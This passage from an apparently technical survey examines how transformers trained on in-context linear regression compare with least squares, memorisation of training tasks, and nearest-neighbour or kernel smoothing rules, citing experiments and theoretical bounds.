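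Liu and colleagues found two causes, one of which is that softmax attention has difficulty multiplying numbers precisely. They proved that a single layer with one attention head cannot square every input exactly. In their experiments, 2-layer transformers learned to copy values and apply linear maps with errors below 10⁻⁸, but an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply only got its error down to 10⁻⁶.

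Changing the architecture alone did not remove the error floor, since a network built from multiplications and convolutions did no better than the transformer under ordinary training. The other cause was random variation between training batches, which hid the small improvements still available. When Liu and colleagues reduced this variation and trained a 3-layer version of the network to compute only the gradient for one step of descent, its error fell to about 10⁻¹³. They had to apply the network repeatedly to solve the whole problem, so the result does not show that a transformer can solve least squares precisely in one pass.

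The training objective may also contribute. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, read out predictions from each layer of a similar model and found that progress slowed in the later layers. They suggest that training does little to make these layers more precise because the error is already very small. The figures of Garg and colleagues fit this explanation, since an error of 0.0006 at 40 examples adds only 0.000015 to a loss that cannot fall below 0.256.

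The gap at 20 examples probably also arises because least squares amplifies any imprecision when k is close to d. Nakkiran shows that this happens in directions that the examples cover very weakly. More examples strengthen the coverage, so the same imprecision matters less at k = 40.

### What counts as a match

Whether the transformer "matches" least squares depends on the purpose of the comparison. Liu and colleagues distinguish a statistical problem, where the aim is a low average error on a stated distribution, from a numerical one, where a method should reach rounding precision on a broad range of inputs. The transformer comes close to the statistical standard and clearly fails the numerical one. Its average error is low enough to rule out the simple baselines, whose errors are much larger, but this does not show that the network carries out a textbook algorithm exactly.

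A useful report of a match gives the distribution, the prompt length and the size of the gap. At k = 40 the gap is 0.0006 in normalised units. The ratio of the two errors is not meaningful because the exact error of least squares is zero.

Confidence intervals measure only part of the uncertainty. Garg and colleagues computed 90% intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the 1,280 measured errors 1,000 times and recalculating the average each time. With 10 examples, the average error of exact least squares on 1,280 prompts would fall between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 90% of tests. Two methods tested on different prompts could differ by several hundredths by chance. Testing both on the same prompts and averaging the differences gives a more precise comparison.

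These intervals describe one trained model, and another seed could produce a better or worse one. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) points out that generating more test cases can make the sampling uncertainty as small as one likes. This does not reduce the variation between seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) therefore trains ten language models with different seeds and reports their spread separately from the bootstrap intervals.

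Garg and colleagues trained three models per dimension and found similar errors on standard prompts. Seeds mattered more in training without a curriculum, where one run at d = 30 never left the plateau. A researcher who tried only that seed might have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

Naim and colleagues propose a stricter standard that requires a model to recover the function's parameters as well as predict accurately on the training distribution. They trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form ax + b. Many reached an average error near zero, but errors grew outside the training range, and mainly for that reason Naim and colleagues conclude that none recovered a and b. This evidence doesn't establish whether a model finds the right parameters on ordinary prompts, which has to be checked directly.

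### The weights behind the predictions

If the k examples stay fixed, the transformer's output is a function of the query alone. The gradient of this function lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the query. For a linear predictor ŵ·x_query, the gradient is ŵ. Garg and colleagues calculated the transformer's gradient on 1,280 prompts and measured its cosine with the true weights. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

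With 20 or more examples, the gradient aligned almost perfectly with w. With fewer, the prompt contains information only about the projection of w onto the span of the examples, so the gradient should be compared with that projection. The two aligned almost perfectly at every prompt length. With k examples in d = 20 dimensions, where k is less than d, even an ideal predictor's gradient would have a cosine of only about √(k/d) with w itself, or 0.71 for 10 examples.

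The check rules out some of the baselines. A nearest-neighbour prediction stays constant until the query moves far enough to change the set of neighbours, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The averaging estimator, like a single gradient step from zero, has a weight vector, but its cosine with w is only about 0.70 at 20 examples and 0.81 at 40.

A cosine does not measure length, so an estimate in the same direction as w but half as long would also score 1. The low prediction errors rule out a large error in length. The gradient also describes the function only near one query, so Garg and colleagues moved the query further away along a random line for three prompts. The predictions stayed close to the true function, or to its projection when k was 10, as long as the query's length was typical of training inputs, roughly 2.7 to 6.3. Fu and colleagues use a broader method, fitting a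 single weight vector to the model's predictions for many random queries.

Hagiwara tested the formula itself for a transformer trained to fit straight lines. Across 1,000 samples, he regressed the model's output on a set of candidate terms built from the prompt. The fit was almost perfect, and only three terms had coefficients clearly different from zero. Together they gave

ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄),

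where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label, C is their covariance and V is the variance of the inputs. This is the least-squares line. The result identifies the function that the model computes but not the procedure, since gradient descent run to convergence and a direct matrix solution would both give this line.

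## Ruling out recall of training prompts and tasks

A transformer could also get accurate weights by recalling them from its training data. To test this, Garg and colleagues calculated how well recall could do at best. Recall of whole prompts is implausible. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the inputs alone contain 800 numbers, so the chance that any training prompt closely resembled a given test prompt is negligible. Recall of tasks is more plausible, because each task is only 20 numbers and training included 32 million tasks.

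### The closest stored task

Imagine a model that has stored the set S of all its training weight vectors and always uses the one closest to the true vector w. Using v in place of w gives an expected squared error of |v − w|² on standard normal queries. The expected normalised error of this imaginary model is therefore

E_w [ min |v − w|²/d ], where the minimum is over all v in S.

Garg and colleagues estimated this quantity by simulation, with 500 test vectors and a fresh set S in each of 20 repetitions. It averaged 0.216 for 32 million stored vectors. The trained transformer's error with 40 examples was 0.0006, about 360 times lower, even though the imaginary model has the unfair advantage of using w itself to choose a stored vector.

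Recall does so badly because 32 million vectors are sparse in 20 dimensions. For an error of at most ε, a stored vector must lie within √(εd) of w, and the volume of that region grows with the 20th power of the distance. Halving the distance to the nearest stored vector therefore takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many vectors, and only cuts the squared error to a quarter. At this rate, matching the transformer would require around 10³³ stored vectors.

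The 0.216 figure applies to a model that picks a single stored vector, and a model that combines several could come closer. Any vector in 20 dimensions is a weighted sum of 20 linearly independent stored vectors, if the coefficients can be negative. But finding those coefficients from the examples is a regression problem with 20 unknowns, so a model that found them would have solved the original problem in different coordinates.

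### Training on fewer tasks or prompts

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers only on prompts generated from a fixed list of weight vectors, with new inputs drawn each time. With 10,000 vectors on the list, the closest one to a new task has an expected error of 0.505, about half that of always predicting zero. A transformer trained on this list nevertheless performed almost as well on new tasks as one trained without this restriction, and 1,000 vectors were enough for non-trivial learning.

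In a separate experiment, Garg and colleagues fixed the set of training prompts, including their inputs. Training on 100,000 distinct prompts produced non-trivial learning, and training on 1 million brought the error close to that of the unrestricted model. They left out the curriculum because setting some coordinates to zero early in training would have created additional prompts. Each of the million prompts came up about 32 times, so the model had some opportunity to memorise them. By the scaling above, a model that relied on recalling their weight vectors would still have had an error of about 0.3 on new tasks.

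The success with 10,000 tasks is an example of the paradox Turnbull and Simon noted, since recall would have given a much lower training loss. Without noise, one example is almost always enough to identify the task from a known list. A model that had memorised the list could then, in principle, predict every later label exactly, while least squares has an error of 0.95 after one example.

### The best predictor for a finite list

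Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, turned this puzzle into a direct test. They trained transformers on lists of different lengths and compared each with two baselines. One is dMMSE, the optimal predictor when every task comes from the training list. For a list w₁, …, w_T, it uses the weight vector

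ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²),

where Sᵢ is the sum of squared errors that wᵢ makes on the examples, σ² is the noise variance, and the pᵢ add up to 1. The other baseline is ridge regression with λ = σ², the optimal penalty when tasks come from the full Gaussian distribution with variance 1.

The worked prompt, with labels 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), shows how dMMSE can beat ridge regression when the true vector is on its list and do worse when it is not. Let σ² be 0.25 and let the list contain (2, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their squared errors on the examples add up to 0, 1 and 2, so dMMSE gives them weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. For the query (0, 1), dMMSE predicts −0.85, much closer to the correct −1 than ridge regression's −0.41. If the list lacks the true vector (2, −1), however, dMMSE predicts 0.12, which is further from −1 than ridge regression's prediction.

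In the main experiments, d was 8, prompts had 16 labelled inputs, and the noise variance was 0.25. Raventós and colleagues drew each list of tasks once from the Gaussian distribution. For each list, they trained an 8-layer transformer on 128 million prompts with fresh inputs and noise. They tested every model on its own list and on new Gaussian tasks. They also measured the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of each baseline.

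With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE. It did nearly as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, its errors moved gradually towards those of ridge regression on both kinds of task.

Raventós and colleagues also increased the number of prompts per task while keeping the list of tasks fixed, which one would expect to strengthen memorisation. The additional prompts moved the model away from ridge regression when the list had 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, but closer to it when the list had 2¹⁵ or more. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, and it was the same whether the additional prompts came from larger batches or more training steps.

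This threshold does not conflict with Garg and colleagues' success with 10,000 tasks. They tested whether the error on new tasks was low, which it can be even below the threshold. The threshold marks the point where further training stops pulling the model towards its list of training tasks.

### Why the result is called non-Bayesian

As the list of training tasks grows, dMMSE approaches ridge regression, so a long enough list would make the two indistinguishable. The transformer switched from dMMSE to ridge regression well before that point. Just above the threshold, the transformer matched ridge regression on new tasks, while dMMSE was still clearly worse.

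dMMSE is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training distribution, and it has the lowest possible training loss. The transformer had a higher loss, so Raventós and colleagues call its behaviour non-Bayesian. However, ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with the Gaussian distribution from which the training tasks were drawn as its prior.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer memorises the list, but imprecisely. They replaced each listed vector in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed dMMSE. They also tested tasks halfway between two listed ones, rescaled to a typical length. On these, a model trained on 32 tasks matched dMMSE, one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression, and one trained on 1,024 fell between the two.

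The effect of dimension is further evidence that the transformer does not rely on a smoothed version of its memorised training tasks. The threshold only doubled each time the dimension doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at d = 8 to 2¹⁵ at d = 16 and 2¹⁶ at d = 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with d. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three dimensions, while dMMSE drifted further from it as d increased.

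The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained, so there is no single number of tasks beyond which transformers generalise. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and the threshold rose when Raventós and colleagues made that network deeper or wider. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used a 2-layer network with the same d and half the noise variance. Its models ended up close to dMMSE when trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and close to ridge regression when trained on 362 or more.

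### Why generalising can win

One family of explanations appeals to simplicity. A program for ridge regression has the same length however many tasks are on the list, whereas a program for dMMSE must include the list. Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a gradual change in the preference between these two predictors. The model's output is a weighted average of their predictions, and the weight on dMMSE is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

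η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower dMMSE's loss is than ridge regression's on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for dMMSE's greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raise the result to a fitted power β. The constants α and γ determine how quickly evidence from training accumulates. Ridge regression has most of the weight early in training because ΔK dominates, but the advantage in loss can later overcome the penalty. A longer list of training tasks makes ΔK larger and ΔL smaller, which both favour ridge regression.

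With only these three fitted constants, the formula reproduced the predictions of transformers trained on linear regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. This is strong evidence that the two baselines describe the transformers' behaviour well, but weaker evidence about its cause because, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, compressed file size may not reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. They also reject the label "non-Bayesian", since a learner that starts with a preference for simple solutions can rationally learn ridge regression.

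Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off from the theory of Bayesian inference in neural networks. For n training samples, this theory favours the solution with the smaller value of

n × loss + c × log n,

where c is roughly the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises c by 10. The simpler solution is then preferable up to about 9,100 samples, after which memorising is. Carroll and colleagues estimated c for their trained networks. As the theory requires, it increased with the number of tasks in networks that memorised and eventually exceeded its value in networks that had learned ridge regression. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which they take as a sign that those networks may have learned dMMSE incompletely.

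Another explanation is that whether a model generalises or memorises depends on which ability develops faster. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied transformers trained on a finite list of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can generalise by counting transitions in the prompt, or memorise by identifying which listed chain produced it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy reproduced this set-up and found that generalisation first prevails over memorisation when the list has about 94 chains. The part of the network that counts transitions takes about the same time to form however long the list is, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever ability develops first receives most of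 the further training signal.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by intervening in training. When they slowed only the generalising part, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by supplying the chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold. The first intervention left the architecture and data unchanged, so the loss and complexity of the finished solutions cannot explain why the threshold moved. The experiment establishes that speed matters for Markov chains, but nobody has shown that the relative speed of memorisation and generalisation decides the outcome in regression.

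In a simpler network, the geometry of the task list is enough to produce a threshold. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a single attention layer without the softmax. As Zhao explains, the theory takes the dimension d to infinity, with the prompt length and the number of tasks growing in proportion to d and the number of training prompts growing in proportion to d². The threshold is at d tasks. With fewer tasks, the task vectors do not span the whole space, so the layer can reduce its training error by ignoring directions that matter for new tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same threshold when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others, whatever the test tasks are.

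For d = 8, this theory predicts a threshold of 8 tasks, about 2,000 times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found. The gap is understandable because one linear attention layer cannot compute the exponential weights of dMMSE, so it cannot accurately recall a long list of tasks. Recall is therefore a much weaker alternative to generalising than it is in a deep transformer.

A learner can generalise to new tasks without losing accuracy on its training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies labels that depend on the input through a single weighted sum, and varies the number of tasks from 24 to 192 at d = 24. More tasks improved predictions on new tasks both for a kernel learner, whose features are fixed in advance, and for a learner that adapts its features. The kernel learner also lost accuracy on the training tasks, whereas the main effect on the adaptive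 learner was the improvement on new tasks.

### When models return to recall

A model that has learned to generalise may later stop doing so. Carroll and colleagues found that with 16 to 128 tasks, their transformers first approached ridge regression and later moved to dMMSE, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* had reported the effect earlier. Training loss improves steadily, so measuring it alone would not reveal that the model had become worse at new tasks.

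The disagreement is about large numbers of training tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for 2 million steps. Up to about 1,024 tasks, the step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. By that rule, a model trained on 4,096 tasks should have started moving away from ridge regression after about twice as many steps as one trained on 1,024. But it kept getting closer until training ended, which suggests that a lack of training time does not explain the threshold.

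Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such models move only towards ridge regression. They measure relative distance, which is 0 for a model that matches ridge regression and 1 for one that matches dMMSE:

½ + (distance to ridge − distance to dMMSE) / (2 × distance between the two).

Suppose the baselines are 0.8 apart, and during training the model's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and its distance to dMMSE from 1.0 to 0.6. The model has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.19 to 0.31. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks over 100,000 steps. Their measurements are compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, who tracked the absolute distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such models to memorise eventually, but this goes beyond their data, since the models' distance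 to ridge regression had not yet started to rise.

Their formula implies that the time until a model is halfway to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. They confirmed this in a simpler problem, where the model estimates the proportions of coloured balls in an urn, although the last two transitions came later than predicted. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors nearly agree, ΔL is close to zero and the time to reach the halfway point approaches infinity.

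Gibson and colleagues instead find evidence of a limit on the capacity to memorise. When trained on between 94 and about 7,000 Markov chains, their transformers generalised first and memorised later. The delay grew so steeply near 7,000 that they infer a second threshold, above which memorisation never takes over. Experiments with a reduced network suggest that the later layers can no longer convert an internal code for each chain into the right predictions. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate based on the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

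Carroll and colleagues do not settle why their models trained on 362 or more tasks kept behaving like ridge regression to the end of training. The Bayesian theory they use implies that the models should always come to behave like dMMSE eventually. They list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change as possible reasons. We cannot tell from a finite training run whether a model will never memorise the training tasks or would take far longer to do so.

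Bai and Huang (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* by exactly solving the training process of a single linear attention layer. The layer's prediction is linear in its trainable weights, so training it amounts to an ordinary regression problem with about d² unknowns. Each training prompt has its own task, and training reuses the same prompts throughout. The error on new prompts rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

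A model that loses in-context learning as training continues may not switch to pure recall. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a different task, which a model could solve either from the prompt or from associations stored in its weights. After long training, in-context learning gave way to a hybrid that used both. The hybrid shared parts of the network with in-context learning and, although it formed more slowly, helped in-context learning emerge. A comparison with only dMMSE and ridge regression would place such a hybrid somewhere between them but would not show how it works.

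## Testing for a nearest-neighbour or kernel rule

A model that recalls nothing from training could still succeed by looking up the examples in the prompt most similar to the query and averaging their labels. This is a serious possibility because a single softmax attention step computes such an average. Testing for it requires describing the baselines in a way that shows how averaging differs from regression.

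### Baselines as weighted sums of labels

Nearly all the baselines make predictions of the form

ŷ = Σ aᵢ yᵢ,

where the weights aᵢ depend on the query and the example inputs but not on the labels. Statisticians call such a rule a linear smoother, and the lecture notes *Regression* (2011) treat least squares as one. The Lasso and dMMSE don't belong to this family. The Lasso uses the labels to decide which entries of its weight vector to set to zero, and dMMSE uses them to choose among stored tasks.

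For an n-nearest-neighbour rule, aᵢ is 1/n for the chosen neighbours and 0 for the rest. A kernel smoother uses

aᵢ = K(x_query, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x_query, xⱼ),

where K is a positive measure of similarity, such as exp(−|x − x′|²/h²). The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. In both rules the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The weights of the linear methods come from inner products. Let s be the list of inner products between each example and the query, sᵢ = xᵢ·x_query, and let G be the matrix of inner products between the examples themselves, Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. Then the lists of weights are:

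- one gradient step from zero: a = (η/k) s
- ridge regression: a = (G + λI)⁻¹ s
- least squares: a = G⁺ s, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G.

One gradient step is therefore a similarity rule too, although its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Each example's weight depends on its relation to the query, but not on how the examples relate to one another. Regression also uses G, which corrects for overlap among the inputs. If the examples were all perpendicular and equally long, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and least squares would differ from one gradient step only by a constant factor.

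For the worked prompt, the weights are:

| Method | Weight on y₁ = 2 | Weight on y₂ = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel smoother, K = exp(xᵢ·x_query) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| One gradient step at rate 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two gradient steps at rate 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Least squares | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first example is perpendicular to the query, so one gradient step gives it zero weight, but least squares gives it a weight of −1. This is because y₁ is the first entry of w and y₂ is the sum of both entries, so subtracting y₁ from y₂ leaves the second entry, which is the correct output for the query. Gradient descent begins to make this correction at its second step.

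When least squares fits a straight line to points in one dimension, it gives a positive weight to points on the same side of the centre as the query and a negative weight to those on the other side. *Linear regression as smoothing* (2022) notes that the size of a weight depends on the point's distance from the centre, not its distance from the query. This is harmless if the function is a straight line, but it can lead to very bad predictions if it isn't. A kernel smoother doesn't assume the function is linear, but it is less accurate when the function is.

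### The range of the labels

A weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1 always lies between the smallest and largest labels, so it cannot match a correct answer outside that range. On ordinary prompts, with a fixed w and standard normal inputs, the k labels and the correct answer are k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The correct answer therefore falls outside the range of the labels with probability 2/(k + 1), which is about 10% for 20 examples and 5% for 40.

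When the correct answer lies outside the range of the labels in the prompt, no weighted average of those labels can match it. Integrating this unavoidable error over the normal distribution gives an expected normalised error of at least 0.035 for 20 examples and 0.015 for 40, even if the weights are chosen with knowledge of the correct answer. The transformer of Garg and colleagues had errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 respectively on standard prompts, so its predictions can't be averages of the labels, whatever measure of similarity sets the weights.

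A more direct test would use only prompts whose correct answer lies outside the range of the labels in the prompt. Those answers would still have to lie within the range the model can output. Naim and colleagues found that the outputs of all their trained models stayed within boundary values, about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one, which depended on the largest and smallest values in training. A model tested on answers beyond those boundaries would fail even if it had learned regression perfectly.

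An experimenter could also measure the weights by changing one label slightly and recording how far the prediction moves. If y₁ in the worked prompt rises from 2 to 2.1, the kernel smoother's prediction rises by 0.027 and the least-squares prediction falls by 0.1. A fall rules out any rule whose weights are non-negative and do not depend on the labels. It doesn't establish that the learner is performing regression, because one gradient step also gives negative weights to examples whose inner product with the query is negative.

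### Queries far from the examples

Garg and colleagues separated the examples from the query so that any neighbour rule should fail. An orthant is the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant, the set of points whose coordinates have a particular pattern of plus and minus signs. For each prompt, they picked one orthant at random and put all the example inputs in it. They drew the query from the usual normal distribution, which almost always placed it in a different orthant, since there are about a million in 20 dimensions.

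The transformer's normalised error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. The rule that averages three neighbours does far worse in the paper's plot because its weights are never negative. As with the neighbour rule on standard prompts, the expected squared error of any weighted-sum rule with weights aᵢ is the squared distance from the query to the point Σ aᵢxᵢ. If no weight is negative, that point stays in the examples' orthant or on its edge. On average, the query differs in sign from the examples in half of its coordinates, and non-negative weights cannot reduce the error in those coordinates below the square of the query's own entry. The expected normalised error is therefore at least 0.5, however many examples there are.

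This bound covers all neighbour rules and kernel smoothers, even those whose weights don't sum to 1. The transformer's error at 40 examples is more than 100 times lower than the bound.

The test is also hard for a single gradient step, because inputs from the same orthant overlap heavily. Two of them have an average inner product of 12.7, compared with an average squared length of 20. Even at the best fixed learning rate, one step from zero has an expected error of 0.89 with 40 examples. To succeed on this test, a learner needs both negative weights and some correction for overlap.

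Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch, which slightly overstates the result. Its errors at the two lengths were about three and seven times those on standard prompts, while least squares has no error at either. In dimensions d = 30 and above, errors on this test also varied widely between models trained with different random seeds, although larger models usually did better.

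### Orthogonal and repeated queries

In another test, Garg and colleagues drew a query perpendicular to every example input, which is possible with up to 19 examples when d = 20. The labels then contain no information about the correct answer, so the best prediction is 0, which gives a normalised error of 1. The transformer's error was close to 1, and even their smallest model, with 0.2 million parameters, reached this optimum.

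Any prediction other than 0 adds its average squared size, divided by d, to the error. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all predict 0 here because every entry of s is 0, while a neighbour rule still returns an average of irrelevant labels. But the added error can be small. A smoother whose weights depend on inner products weights all the examples equally, so its expected error is 1 + 1/k, or 1.05 with 19 examples. An error that looks close to 1 on a plot is therefore weak evidence against a rule that averages many examples, and the size of the predictions would be more informative.

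They also set the query equal to one of the examples, chosen at random. The transformer's errors were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005 with 10, 20 and 40 examples. Copying the nearest label gives zero error on this test, as does least squares on noiseless data. A kernel smoother with a narrow enough bandwidth comes close to the right answer.

The three-neighbour rule fails because it gives two-thirds of the weight to other examples, which in 20 dimensions are almost never close to the query. One gradient step also fails. With 40 examples, its expected error is 0.82 at a learning rate of 1 and 0.19 at the best fixed learning rate.

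The table puts the tests together, with the most favourable fixed learning rate for the gradient step in each column.

| Method | Different orthant, k = 40 | Orthogonal query, k = 19 | Repeated query, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | at least 0.5 | above 1 | 0 |
| Three nearest neighbours | at least 0.5 | above 1 | far above 0.001 |
| One gradient step | 0.89 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Least squares | 0 | 1 | 0 |
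| Transformer | 0.004 | close to 1 | 0.0005 |

The orthant test provides most of the evidence against a nearest-neighbour rule, since copying the nearest label passes the repeated-query test perfectly. A composite rule that copied a label when the query matched an example and did something else otherwise would still have to produce low error when the query is far from every example in the prompt.

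### Attention as a kernel smoother

These results concern a 12-layer network trained on linear functions. The case for neighbour rules starts from the attention step itself. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes standard attention as a kernel smoother with an exponential kernel. If the contents are labels and the scores are multiples of xᵢ·x_query, the output is

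ŷ = Σ exp(c xᵢ·x_query) yᵢ / Σ exp(c xᵢ·x_query),

where c is a number that training can adjust.

When all inputs have length 1, the exponential kernel gives a Gaussian kernel smoother, because |xᵢ − x_query|² = 2 − 2xᵢ·x_query. A larger inner product always means a smaller distance, and the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. If lengths vary, the exponential kernel also favours longer inputs, so the example with the most weight need not be the nearest one.

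The same computation can be both a kernel method and a step of gradient descent. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) show in *Softmax > Linear* that, for classification with unit-length inputs, a softmax attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on a function built from Gaussian kernels. The step size adapts to the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie near the query. Since either label fits this layer, it is more useful to test whether the layer corrects for overlap among the examples.

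Training can also set the bandwidth. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analyse a single softmax attention unit that takes a weighted average of the example labels, where training adjusts only the similarity scores that set the weights. They prove that the best unit averages over a wider neighbourhood when the training functions change slowly or the labels are noisy, and over a narrower one when the functions change quickly. A wide neighbourhood averages out noise but includes distant labels that may be wrong for the query. The best unit averages all the labels if the functions are constant and uses only the nearest example's label if they change abruptly.

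The main proofs assume inputs on a sphere and functions of similar steepness. Under these assumptions, the unit works on new functions of about the same steepness, but does worse if the steepness alone changes. It learns from its training tasks how close an example must be to the query to count, and the labels in the prompt supply everything else.

### When training produces a nearest-neighbour rule

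Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, prove that gradient descent can produce the extreme case, a one-nearest-neighbour rule, in a single-head softmax attention layer with a fixed value matrix. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, and the labels can be random signs (+1 or −1) unrelated to the inputs. The training target is the label of the example nearest to the query.

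Training starts with all the adjustable weights at zero except one, which keeps attention away from the blank label in the query's own position. From this start, two numbers are enough to describe the training. One multiplies the inner products, like c above, and grows without limit, so attention increasingly concentrates on the nearest example and the loss tends to zero.

Finite training only approximates the nearest-neighbour rule, and the approximation is better when the nearest example is much closer to the query than the next nearest. If the two largest inner products are 0.9 and 0.8, c has to reach about 46 before the nearer example gets 99% of their combined weight. The guarantee for new data on the sphere therefore depends on how far the query is from a point where the nearest label would change. In experiments with ordinary random starting weights, in 8 and 16 dimensions and with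 16 to 64 examples, the layer still learned the rule. Its error fell much faster on test prompts whose queries were kept away from points where the nearest label changes.

The proof shows that the architecture and training method can learn a nearest-neighbour rule, but in a set-up where training rewards only that rule. The labels can be pure noise, so there may be no underlying function to infer, and the correct answer is defined as the nearest example's label. In linear regression, copying the nearest label would leave a large error that training could reduce.

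Averaging several neighbours is harder than copying one. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, Wu and Cao (2026) consider majority votes with labels of +1 and −1 and inputs on a sphere. They prove that a one-layer softmax transformer with fixed weights cannot directly compute the vote of the n nearest examples for odd n from 3 to k − 2. Any setting of the weights gives the wrong answer on some prompt, even among prompts whose distances are clearly different.

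With three neighbours, for example, no single rate of decay in attention works for every arrangement of distances. The second and third neighbours must be able to outvote the first, so attention can't fall off too quickly with distance. But more distant examples must never outvote the nearest three, however many there are, so it can't fall off too slowly either. The theorem proves that bad prompts exist, but not how common they are.

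The same kind of layer succeeds if it can produce n − 1 intermediate outputs before its answer (chain of thought). At each step it selects the nearest remaining example, using position codes to mask the ones it has already chosen. Gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified training set-up that draws new random position codes in each epoch. Garg and colleagues' transformer produces no intermediate outputs, but it has 12 layers, so the impossibility result for one layer doesn't apply to it.

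### Smooth functions and their dimension

Kernel smoothing makes more sense when all we know about a function is that nearby inputs have similar labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* studies such functions on a curved surface of dimension d inside a space of higher dimension D. It assumes that the labels are noiseless and that two labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between their inputs to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1.

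The construction that reproduces a Gaussian kernel smoother exactly has five layers. The first four compute the squared distance from the query to every example, using attention with a simpler function in place of the softmax. The last layer applies the softmax to these distances and averages the labels. The construction needs up to kD attention heads in each layer, which would be 800 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions, while Garg and colleagues' model has 8.

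Given enough training tasks, the best transformer of this type has an expected squared error that shrinks at least as fast as

k^(−2α/(2α + d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. This rate is the best possible when labels are noisy. Without noise, simply copying the nearest label does better, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2α/d). Both exponents contain the dimension of the surface, not of the surrounding space. For α = 1 on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error at the faster rate takes about twice as many examples. In 20 dimensions it takes about 1,000 times as many. A regression method that can assume linearity needs only 20 noiseless examples to remove the error altogether, so a network trained on linear functions has a great deal to gain from abandoning neighbour and kernel rules.

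The guarantee is about accuracy and does not establish whether training produces a kernel smoother. To check, the same study trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on an ordinary sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 for prompts with 4 examples, 0.75 for 8, 0.69 for 16 and 0.67 for 32.

These correlations are suggestive, but a correlation across only 4 numbers can easily be high by chance, and the average p-value in that case was 0.14. Any weights that fall with distance would also correlate with a Gaussian kernel, and the scores in one layer do not determine what the whole network does with the labels. Changing labels one at a time, as described above, would test the network's output directly.

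### How two smoothers make a gradient step

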